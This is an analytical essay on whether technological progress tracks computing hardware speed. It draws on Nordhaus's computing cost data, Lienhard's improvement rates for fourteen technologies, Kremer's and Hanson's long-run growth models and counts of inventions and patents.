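# Does technological progress track the speed of computing hardware?

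## What it means for progress to track computing speed

Computing hardware has improved faster and for longer than any other product on record, and many forecasters assume that it drives technological progress in general. Their reasoning is that people use computers to design new things, including better computers, so each faster generation should make the next advance come sooner. If that is right, one can infer the pace of technological progress from the speed of computers, and faster hardware will accelerate progress in every field.

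The best-known version of the idea comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". The line is quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI. *The Second Machine Age*, a later popular book, extended the claim to "technical progress" as a whole. But the Slate Star Codex post *1960* points out that the economy's doubling time, after shrinking for most of history, stopped shrinking around 1960, when electronic computers were already improving quickly. The essay *Scientific stagnation* objects that the remaining problems may get harder as fast as computing power grows, so the two would cancel out. Evidence can't settle the question until "computing speed" and "progress"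 are defined more precisely than they usually are in forecasts.

### Serial speed, throughput and price-performance

Hardware speed is the number of operations per second that computing equipment performs, and it is commonly stated in three ways. *Serial speed* is how fast one processor completes steps that must follow one another. *Throughput* is the total over all processors working in parallel. *Price-performance* is the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Some jobs need serial speed and gain little from the other two. For example, a program that traces a planet's orbit needs the present position to compute the next one, so a second processor does not help. A search through a million documents, by contrast, can be split among a million processors.

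For decades the distinction between measures of speed hardly mattered, because a typical personal computer carried out its instructions one after another and a faster machine was faster by every measure. Around 2004, clock rates (the number of steps a processor takes per second) stopped climbing. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes this to the power that higher rates consume. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip, which raised the total number of instructions a chip could carry out per second more than the speed at which it could work through a single sequence of them.

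Growth in serial speed slowed the most. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) combined results from successive versions of the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard test suite. The scores mainly reflect serial speed, though some programs also run faster with extra processors. Scores grew by about 26 percent a year on the versions of the 1990s, 14 percent on those introduced in 2000 and 2007, and 10.5 percent on the 2017 version. The average desktop became ten times faster in the decade after 1992, then took about twenty years to become ten times faster again.

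The throughput of the largest supercomputers kept growing, by about 58 percent a year between November 2006 and June 2026. William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gives the speed of the largest machine of November 2006 as 280,600 billion arithmetic operations per second, from 131,072 processors. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers, put the leader of June 2026, China's LineShine, at 2.198 billion billion, nearly 8,000 times as many. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores, each clocked at 1.55 gigahertz according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is about half the clock rate of a desktop chip that Nordhaus priced at $218 in late 2005. The gain in throughput came from having about a hundred times as many processors and from each one doing more arithmetic per second.

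Price-performance showed no break in 2004 either, at least in the series of instructions per second per dollar that MIRI compiled. So a forecast that holds for one kind of speed may fail badly for another. Kurzweil's 2005 chart of clock speed relied on an industry projection through 2016, and actual clock speeds fell far short of it.

### Measuring the rate of progress

The rate of progress is the proportional improvement per year in some stated measure. Three common measures can give quite different rates for the same years.

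The most direct meaning is the improvement of a single device, but even that depends on the test. Nordhaus and a colleague took 30 personal computers sold within an eleven-month period and compared their scores on two commercial benchmarks. Performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on the other, and nobody they asked could explain the difference. US government price indexes for computers fell by between 18 and 31 percent a year, depending on the index and period, while Nordhaus's cost of a computation fell by more than 50 percent a year over similar periods. Part of the reason for this larger gap is that people buy whole computers, not computations. The $218 chip mentioned above was part of an $809 machine, and the disk drive, ports and case were getting cheaper much more slowly than the chip.

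Economists usually track technology through a broader measure, total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Improving a device raises total factor productivity only in proportion to the device's share of the economy, so a dramatic advance in a small industry can leave national productivity almost unchanged. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so Nordhaus roughly estimates that the same rate of improvement contributed over twenty times as much in 2000.

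Counts of inventions or patents have a different weakness, since they give the transistor the same weight as a better paper clip. They also leave the rate of progress ambiguous. If a list of 1,000 inventions grows by 50 a year, its growth rate is 5 percent, but once the list has doubled, the same 50 a year is only 2.5 percent. The rate of progress has then held steady if it is defined as inventions per year, but halved if it is defined as percentage growth.

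### Correlation, tools and researchers

People who say that progress tracks hardware can mean one of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The *correlation claim* is only that hardware and progress rise together, and nearly everything that grew during the twentieth century would meet that standard. Even within a single industry, smooth growth makes causes hard to identify. A study described by MIT News compared a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Both fitted past data equally well. When production grows exponentially, the two rules produce the same curve, so the data cannot distinguish the effect of time from that of experience. Computing speed also rose with time and production, so it is another possible cause.

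The *tool claim* is that faster computers make human researchers more productive. This is surely true to some extent, but the parts of the job that computers don't speed up limit the gain. Burroughs, an adding machine company, reported in 1909 that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add columns by hand could do the same work in a minute and a half with its machine. If adding took up a third of the clerk's day, this sixfold speed-up would raise his total output by about 38 percent. Even an infinitely fast machine would raise it by only 50 percent, because the other two thirds of his work would take as long as before. Computing and the rest of the job are *complements*, meaning that a shortage of one limits the use of the other. A laboratory that spends most of its time growing cells or waiting for deliveries faces the same limit.

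The much stronger *researcher claim* is that computers do the research themselves, so faster hardware means faster thinking. The kind of speed matters a great deal here. If a program needs a year to reason its way to a result, doubling the serial speed cuts that to six months. Doubling the throughput allows two such programs to run at once, but neither thinks any faster. Doubling the price-performance lets the owner run two for the price of one. How much sooner two programs finish than one depends on whether the problem can be split between them. Even very fast programs would have to wait for a clinical trial or a chip factory, so the researcher claim still needs an argument that such delays do not dominate.

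### Proportional and logarithmic tracking

Even if hardware does drive progress, we still need a rule for how progress depends on computing speed, and the two rules people most often have in mind lead to very different futures.

Under *proportional tracking*, the rate of progress *g* is proportional to hardware speed *S*, so *g* = *kS* for some constant *k*. If hardware becomes a thousand times faster, progress does too, and a century's worth of improvement takes about 37 days. Progress continues at that pace even if hardware never improves again. If *S* doubles every two years, so does *g*, and the technology follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the technology is the hardware itself, its speed feeds back into its own growth, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

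Under *logarithmic tracking*, the rate of progress depends on how fast hardware is improving. Results rise with the logarithm of speed, so *R* = *a* + *b* log₂*S*, where *R* might be a rating in a game or the logarithm of some measure such as accuracy. Each doubling of speed adds the same step *b*. If speed doubles every *T* years, results improve by *b*/*T* a year, regardless of how fast the hardware already is. A one-time thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, so it adds about ten steps but doesn't make later progress any faster.

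The table shows a technology that starts out improving by 1 percent a year, on the assumption that hardware speed doubles every two years and is the only source of improvement.

| What hardware does | Rate of progress if tracking is proportional | Rate of progress if tracking is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years for twenty years | Rises about a thousandfold | Stays at 1 percent a year |
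| Then doubles only every four years | Keeps rising, but takes four years to double | Falls to 0.5 percent a year |
| Then stops improving | Stays at its peak | Falls to zero |

The rows where hardware improvement slows are the useful ones for testing. If progress tracks computing speed proportionally, it should stay fast when faster machines stop arriving, but if it tracks speed logarithmically, it should falter at once, however powerful the existing machines are.

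Other relationships are possible between the proportional and logarithmic rules. The rate of progress might rise only weakly with hardware speed, for example with an elasticity of 0.1, meaning that 1 percent more speed raises the rate by 0.1 percent. A thousandfold speed-up would then only double the rate of progress. So evidence that progress sped up somewhat in the computer age is far from enough to confirm the proportional rule. The rules are even harder to tell apart if every advance makes the next one harder. Research could then follow the proportional rule at any given moment and still produce only steady progress from steadily doubling hardware, which the logarithmic rule also predicts.

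### The hardware record

Testing these predictions requires a history of computing hardware. The longest is Nordhaus's, which covers 253 devices and runs from nineteenth-century pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the computers of 2006.

Nordhaus's main problem was comparing machines that did different jobs. He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in eighty. For early calculators, which mostly just added, he used the time an addition takes. For the first electronic computers he drew on formulas by Hans Moravec, who measured the information a machine delivers per second, and Kenneth Knight, who fitted his formula to the performance of real machines on real applications. For later machines he used ratings in millions of instructions per second, and then scores on benchmark suites such as SPEC. He linked these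 measures into one index, and for the cost series he divided the index by what each machine cost to own and run.

A chain of that length could easily drift, so Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The timing showed it to be 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. The early part of the series is much less reliable. Estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented.

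Over the whole period, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the fall coming after the Second World War. The best prewar machines were ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Nordhaus estimates that improvement was around 3 percent a year before the war, roughly the pace of the economy as a whole, and 45 percent a year after 1945. These rates are logarithmic, so 45 percent means that a dollar bought about 57 percent more computing each year. A statistical test places the break at 1944, though it cannot confidently distinguish that year from its neighbours. Nordhaus's regression by decade shows that postwar improvement was uneven.

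| Period | Fall in cost of computation (logarithmic, percent a year) | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years |

For the years before 1945 the same regression gives a fall of 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from none.

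Much of this trend predates Moore's law, though people often use that name for all of it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year. He afterwards revised the doubling time to two years. His rule describes how densely engineers can pack components, not how fast computers run, and Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

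In the series, the median machine of 2000–2006 was about 500 million times as fast as the median machine of the 1940s, so proportional tracking predicts that technologies that depend on computing would be improving about 500 million times faster by the end of the period. With an elasticity of 0.1, the factor is about seven. Logarithmic tracking predicts a jump in the rate of progress in the mid-1940s, followed by ups and downs that match the hardware, with slower progress around 1980 and faster progress in the decade after 1985. Calculating machines were few and barely improving in the century before 1940, so under either rule they can explain little of any acceleration in that period.

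In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) read the record as gradual acceleration rather than one sharp break. They studied information storage, transmission capacity and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and fitted a flexible curve, *y* = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ), in which *t* is time and λ sets the shape. At λ = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. When λ is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking and reaches zero at a finite date. All six estimates of λ were negative by a statistically significant margin, so information technology had been improving faster than exponentially. The dates at which the fitted curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful,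 and infinite performance is physically impossible anyway.

Nordhaus's model of two exponentials joined at a break and Kurzweil's double exponential fitted the data about equally well. Nagy and colleagues could reject only the plain exponential. They also declined to treat the break as a technological revolution, sensibly, since a model that allows one change of trend can't rule out another. The choice of model matters because logarithmic tracking predicts steady progress since the break if the growth rate has been constant, but gradually accelerating progress if doubling times keep shrinking.

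But their data came from a 2006 collection, and several of the trends have weakened since. MIRI notes that memory chip capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. The long fall in hard-disk storage prices stopped after floods in Thailand wrecked factories in October 2011, and prices were still fairly flat in 2014.

The latest measurement of price-performance covers AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It found that from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance a dollar bought grew by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.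 Epoch AI had earlier estimated doubling times of 2.07 years for the graphics processors common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top ones. The two estimates cover different purchases and use different methods, so the newer figure is only weak evidence of a speed-up. It also relies on the peak performance in manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads may not reach.

Epoch's 49 percent compares with a postwar average of 57 percent on the same scale in Nordhaus's data, and 110 percent in his fastest decade. AI chips have therefore been getting cheaper at about the normal postwar pace, and this comparison shows no sign of the ever-shorter doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising much faster, 2.5-fold a year, according to an Epoch estimate cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is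 sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Most of the difference is due to buyers spending more money.

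## How fast technologies improved, from medieval clocks to microchips

If technologies were already improving at an accelerating rate before electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, computing did not start the acceleration. Checking this requires measurements of individual technologies over centuries, which few people have collected. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, the mechanical engineer John Lienhard (1979) gathered them for fourteen technologies, from medieval clocks to microchips.

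### Fourteen technologies on one scale

Lienhard wanted to compare only improvements that depended on ingenuity. A technology qualified if it was too complex for a few inventions to perfect, and if engineers had tried hard to improve the feature he measured. He therefore counted the speed of vehicles but not the number of passengers they hold. He left out the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the size of ships, because he doubted that anyone cared much about size for its own sake. He accepted the depth of wells because drillers went deeper to reach oil.

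Two further rules settled where each record should stop. A technology ended when a different kind of device replaced it, as electrical timekeeping replaced clockwork. It was "complete" when inventors had no room left to improve it. Steam engine efficiency, for example, stopped following its old trend around 1850 because of the available materials and the laws of thermodynamics.

To put such different things on one scale, Lienhard supposed that people come to expect a certain proportional improvement from a device over an engineer's working life, which he took to be thirty years. If quality multiplies by *n* in that time, then

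*Q*/*Q*₀ = *n*^((*t* − *t*₀)/30)

where *Q* is the quality in year *t* and *Q*₀ the quality in the starting year *t*₀. The time constant, meaning the years a technology takes to improve by a factor of e (about 2.72), is *T* = 30/ln *n*. A technology that doubles in quality every thirty years has a time constant of 43 years, and one that improves tenfold has a time constant of 13.

Clocks have the longest record. Lienhard measured their accuracy as the number of days a clock runs before it is wrong by one second. The first mechanical clocks were off by perhaps half an hour a day, the astronomer Tycho Brahe's by about 30 seconds around 1580, and the US Naval Observatory's by 0.015 seconds in 1904. Accuracy had to double only every thirty years to produce that 120,000-fold improvement. It rose faster than the trend in the eighteenth century, when governments offered prizes for clocks that kept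 time at sea, and then stalled until the trend caught up. Greenwich Observatory's clock of 1850 was no more accurate than the one that had won John Harrison his prize ninety years earlier.

Lienhard compiled nine of the series himself, four of them from the *Guinness Book of World Records*. Four more came from a 1973 article by Chauncey Starr and Richard Rudman, and the last from a 1977 article on microelectronics. The yearly rates in the table's final column follow from his values of *n*.

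| Technology and measure | Years | Factor *n* gained in 30 years | Time constant (years) | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 45.1 | 2% |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 3% |
| Flight, maximum height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 31.0 | 3% |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 48.5 | 2% |
| Well drilling, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 32.5 | 3% |
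| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 11% |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Electric lamps, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 6% |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 13 | 8% |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 4.5 | 25% |
| Particle accelerators, particle energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 2.6 | 47% |
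| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion | 1.1 | 151% |
| Integrated circuits, components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 billion | 1.4 | 104% |

The records for computers and circuits cover less than thirty years, so their values of *n* are projections of how much these technologies would gain if they kept improving.

### The acceleration came before computers

The four technologies that began before 1830 have time constants between 31 and 49 years, with an average near forty. Later ones start out faster. Lienhard fitted an exponential curve to the ten that began after 1830:

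*T* = 40 e^(−(*t*₀ − 1832)/35.8)

On this curve, a technology invented 36 years after another has a time constant smaller by a factor of e. The correlation is 0.92. But he found that each technology, once established, kept improving at its original rate, so progress accelerated because newer technologies improved faster than older ones.

The acceleration began before computers existed, which makes it hard to credit computers with it. By 1896, when the radio record begins, Lienhard's curve had already fallen to 6.7 years, a sixth of its value before the 1830s. Radio and aircraft are weaker evidence because their records run into the 1960s. Refrigeration is stronger evidence because it improved five times as fast as clocks had, and its record ends in 1936, before electronic computers existed.

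The arrival of computers doesn't show up as a second break either. By Nordhaus's figures, a dollar bought roughly 500 times as much computing in 1959 as in 1945. If technologies improved in proportion to the computing a dollar could buy, one invented in 1959 should have improved hundreds of times as fast as one invented in 1945. Lienhard's data include the computer, from 1945, and the integrated circuit, from 1959, and the integrated circuit improved slightly more slowly. This is only one pair, but the prediction is too high by a factor of hundreds.

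Land transport is the best case for testing whether computers speed up an old technology. Its rate of improvement was the same after 1945 as before, but Lienhard's series ends in 1965, with a car that reached 614 miles per hour, and computers had had little chance to help by then. At the old rate, the record would have reached about 1,190 miles per hour by 1997. The British car Thrust SSC set a new record of 763 that year, well below the old trend, even though its designers had far better computers than anyone had in 1965. Few teams were still competing for the record, so the shortfall is weak evidence about how useful computers were to those that did. It does suggest that computers can't make up for a lack of money and interest.

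Lienhard thought the change came about because technology had begun to "breed more technology". He connected this with the rise of industrial research laboratories and professional engineers, and quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who called the method of invention the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. He wrote the change as an equation in which *T* is constant until 1832 and then falls at a rate proportional to itself, d*T*/d*t* = −*T*/35.8. The equation fits the data, but it contains no measure of existing technology, laboratories or engineers, and any cause that grew steadily after the 1830s would produce the same curve, so the fit doesn't establish his explanation.

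The growth of organised research is a plausible candidate for that cause. On Lienhard's curve, the rate of improvement of new technologies doubles every 25 years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) cites historical estimates that the number of American engineers doubled every ten years and the number of "important" discoveries every twenty. If engineers were the cause, each 1% increase in their number would have raised the rate of improvement by about 0.4%. Two rising curves can't prove that, but engineers, unlike computers, were already around in the nineteenth century.

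The date 1832 needs some caution because it is only the year when the fitted curve crosses forty years. Economic historians put the break in about the same period. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom places the turning point in American growth between 1790 and 1830, with further acceleration over the rest of the century.

### How much the pattern depends on Lienhard's choices

Fourteen technologies are a small sample, and Lienhard picked them by hand. Only clocks and steam power have records that start before 1790, so the claim of a constant rate in earlier centuries relies almost entirely on clocks.

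The trend depends little on the last two points on the curve, computers and integrated circuits, so it does not merely reflect progress in computing. Fitting the same curve to the other eight technologies that began after 1830 gives a time constant that shrinks by a factor of e every 38 years, compared with 36 before, and a correlation of 0.86. The new curve predicts a time constant of 1.4 years for a technology that began in 1959, exactly what Lienhard found for integrated circuits. For 1945 it predicts 2.0 years, while the actual figure for computers was 1.1. So computers improved faster than the trend, but most of their speed is what one would have expected of anything invented in the 1940s. Fitting only the six technologies from the nineteenth century gives about as steep a decline, but with a correlation of 0.76 on six points it could be chance.

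The choice of measure is a more serious problem. For refrigeration, Lienhard used the inverse of the absolute temperature, minus its value at room temperature. Physicists have good reasons to prefer this measure, and it can rise without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. If we instead measure cold by the number of degrees below room temperature, the machine of 1860 reached 65 and the best apparatus of 1933 reached 298. That is less than a fivefold improvement in 73 years. By this measure, the time constant is 48 years instead of 9.8, and refrigeration improved no faster than medieval clocks.

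Other entries depend just as much on the choice of measure. Squaring any measure halves its time constant, so aircraft would have a time constant of 6.5 years if Lienhard had used their kinetic energy instead of their speed. The energy of particles in an accelerator can grow indefinitely even though their speed can't exceed that of light. Saying how much faster radio improved than the clock requires assuming that a doubling of broadcast frequency is worth as much as a doubling of clock accuracy.

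Lienhard's rules also make it hard for an established technology to show a change in its rate of improvement. A much better method counts as a replacement and starts a new series, as electrical and atomic clocks did. A technology counts as complete once physical limits slow its progress. The period in between will therefore look fairly steady. Lienhard was less strict with land transport, putting steam carriages, locomotives and record-breaking cars into a single series. If he had treated clocks that way, the series would have shown their accuracy rising sharply in the twentieth century.

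Later data contradict the finding that rates never change. The number of components on the integrated circuits in the table doubled every year, but under Moore's revised rule it doubled every two years, which raises the time constant from 1.4 years to 2.9. Nordhaus's costs of computation imply time constants between about 1.4 and 4.5 years, depending on the postwar decade. New technologies also tend to have short records that begin when the device barely works, which makes their improvement look faster. The first liquid-fuelled rockets hardly left the ground, so any decent rocket was a huge proportional improvement.

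Lienhard's exact numbers therefore deserve little weight. There is better support for the broader observation that many technologies of the late nineteenth century improved faster than those of the eighteenth.

### The forecast for later inventions

Lienhard used his curve to forecast that devices invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of e every eight months, or about five million times per decade. The curve gives even shorter times for later inventions, and we can compare these forecasts with what happened.

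One of the fastest-improving technologies since then is next-generation DNA sequencing, which reads millions of DNA fragments at once and went on sale in 2005. For a technology that started that year, the curve gives a time constant of 0.32 years, which means the cost of sequencing should have fallen by a factor of 23 every year. A human genome that cost about $10 million in 2005 would have cost less than a millionth of a dollar by 2015. The actual cost by then was roughly $1,000. That ten-thousandfold improvement in ten years gives a time constant of about 1.1 years, the same as in Lienhard's table for computers, a technology from 1945. Sequencing therefore improved less than a third as fast as it would have if the trend had continued.

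DNA sequencing is also a hand-picked example, and single examples can mislead. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) surveyed technologies much more widely in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Researchers had measured performance over long periods in only about thirty domains, which cover less than 15 percent of the patents. In those domains, technologies improve faster if their patents are more central in the network of citations between patents, so Singh and colleagues used the average centrality of patents in each remaining domain to estimate its rate of improvement.

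The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages client-server networks. If the top figure is the exponent in the growth equation, the time constant is about five months, which is shorter than the eight months Lienhard forecast for devices of 1979. If it is growth from one year to the next, the time constant is about ten months, and none of the 1,757 domains in the patent system improves as fast as Lienhard forecast. The slowest domains are improving at about the pace of the medieval clock. Technologies of the same era evidently differ far more in speed than a curve based on starting dates would suggest.

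The fastest domains are mostly software, which suggests that computing drives progress, or at least that it is a field where improvement comes easily. The main objection is that these estimates have the least support. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so the estimated rates for software depend on a relationship established mostly in other kinds of technology.

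Studies of many technologies have found that each improves at a roughly constant percentage rate over the long run, with random ups and downs. Computers became vastly more powerful while researchers were recording much of this data. Under proportional tracking, rates of improvement should have risen with computing speed, but they didn't. Constant rates are compatible with logarithmic tracking, but we would also see them if computers had no effect.

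The same review cites a finding that complicates Lienhard's explanation. One study of the thirty domains found that performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Patents are only a rough measure of research effort, but this suggests that more research does not fully explain improvement within a domain. Some technologies may be easier to improve, for example because their parts interact less, so engineers can change one without redesigning the others.

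### Population and the spread of knowledge

Records of individual technologies go back to the Middle Ages at best. For earlier periods, economists have to use cruder indicators, most commonly population size. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used population to study technology from one million BC to 1990.

His model has two parts. The first is the theory of Thomas Malthus that technology limited population for most of history. A better plough fed more people, and their number grew until each was as poor as before. The second part is that ideas are not used up. A wheel costs the same effort to invent whether a thousand people use it or a million, so a larger population should contain more inventors and benefit everyone at no extra cost. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the growth rate of technology is *gp*, where *p* is population and *g*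 is research productivity per person. Combining the two parts gives

(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = *gp*/(1 − *α*)

where *α* is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This is proportional tracking with people in place of hardware, and taken literally it also reaches infinity at a finite date.

The population estimates fit this surprisingly well until recently. Population grew less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Growth reached 2 percent in the 1960s, then began to fall even though population was still rising. Kremer attributes the fall to people having fewer children once they are rich enough. If he is right, population stopped being a useful measure of technology at about the time computers arrived.

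The strongest objection concerns the data. Kremer's ancient figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and there was no count of the world's population in 5000 BC. Another long series would not provide much of a check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates also draw heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* tested whether growth was proportional to population and rejected the claim. In a discussion of that paper, David Roodman, who had modelled the same history, replied that acceleration doesn't require strict proportionality. He estimated that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has risen in proportion to output raised to the power of about 0.55.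 He also conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to an argument in words.

A second weakness of the long series is that Kremer uses the level of population to explain its growth, and also infers technology from population. He also ran a test that avoids this problem. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have become more technologically advanced.

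By 1500, the regions' levels of technology roughly followed their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The sample is only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. But it is decent evidence that the number of people affects the pace of invention, and none of these societies had computing hardware.

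Hanson thought growth over the same period had instead come in a few distinct modes, each steady while it lasted, with rare jumps between them. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong (1998), who had built his series on Kremer's population figures, so Hanson was reinterpreting much of the same evidence.

Hanson modeled each growth mode as an exponential and joined the old one, *x*, to the new one, *y*, with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). A large *a* makes the new mode take over abruptly, while an *a* near zero makes the change gradual. In the version he preferred, world output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming becomes dominant around 4900 BC, but the transition to industry is so gradual that industry overtakes farming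 only in 2020. His average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve of continuous acceleration, which goes to infinity in 2004.

With so few modes, it is easy to find a pattern that isn't there. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the forager and early farming eras pretty poor. The model has also done poorly on recent growth, which should be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years but has slowed instead. According to the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of world output that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still.

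Hanson proposed that communication among specialists drove the industrial mode. From about 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while the world economy needed about a century to double. The economy reached a similar pace much later. Hanson rightly considers this weak evidence. If his account is correct, a small, fast-growing activity can exist inside a slow economy for more than a century before the whole economy speeds up. He pointed out that computer hardware had also been doubling every year or two for decades, and he thought a new mode might eventually double the economy in about two weeks. On this view, slow growth during the first decades of computing doesn't refute the idea that hardware will transform the economy. But Hanson also says that almost all fast-growing sectors slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them, so rapid improvement in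 hardware is little reason on its own to expect a transformation.

### Counting inventions

Another approach is to count inventions directly. The most pessimistic result comes from Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and, as he remarks, the invention of the computer. According to Reason (2005), US patents per resident also peaked, in the mid-1910s, and had fallen by half by 1985 before recovering to three quarters of the peak by 1999.

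Huebner measures innovations *per head*, so a decline in his measure doesn't necessarily mean fewer innovations in total. World population nearly quadrupled during the twentieth century, so if innovations per head had halved, the world would still have produced almost twice as many each year. Huebner accepts that there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. His figures are closer to a measure of research productivity than of progress, and they are an imperfect measure even of that, because many of the extra people lived in poor countries with few laboratories. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, takes the decline to mean that a smaller share of the world's people produce innovations. The American patent figures partly avoid the problem of population growth in poor countries because they count only US residents, but changes in patent law affect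 them.

Subjective lists may also be biased against recent inventions, because an invention from 1990 has had less time to prove its importance than one from 1870. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a later researcher compared Huebner's index with three others and found a correlation of 0.865 with the one in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. That makes it unlikely that Huebner's index reflects only one editor's taste, but historians could share the bias against recent inventions.

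Huebner concluded that technology was approaching a limit set by economics or the human brain, and that by 2004 it was 85 percent of the way there. That figure comes mostly from the curve he chose. He fitted a modified bell shape, which assumes that innovation rises to a peak and then falls, so any downturn in the data implies a limit. A pause before another burst of innovation would look the same at first. The downturn is still evidence against the idea that computers greatly multiply each person's inventiveness, at least up to the 1980s.

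Equal weighting is a problem here too, since Huebner's source lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to find the important inventions by comparing the text of patents. They looked for patents that are unlike earlier ones but resemble later ones, on the theory that a breakthrough introduces ideas that others take up. Using text instead of citations let them build an index from 1840 to 2010, because the patent office didn't record citations consistently until after 1947, according to the American Economic Association's summary.

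The index moves in waves. Electricity and transport drove the wave in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove the wave in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communication drove the wave after 1980. In an earlier version of the paper, Kelly and colleagues report that the index, unlike a raw count of patents, strongly predicts productivity, both for the whole economy and for individual sectors.

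With this method, early patents in a fashionable field can look like breakthroughs because the whole field adopted new vocabulary at once and many later patents use the same words. The method also misses inventions that firms keep secret or can't patent. The index is least certain in its last years, since the inventions that would resemble recent patents may not exist yet.

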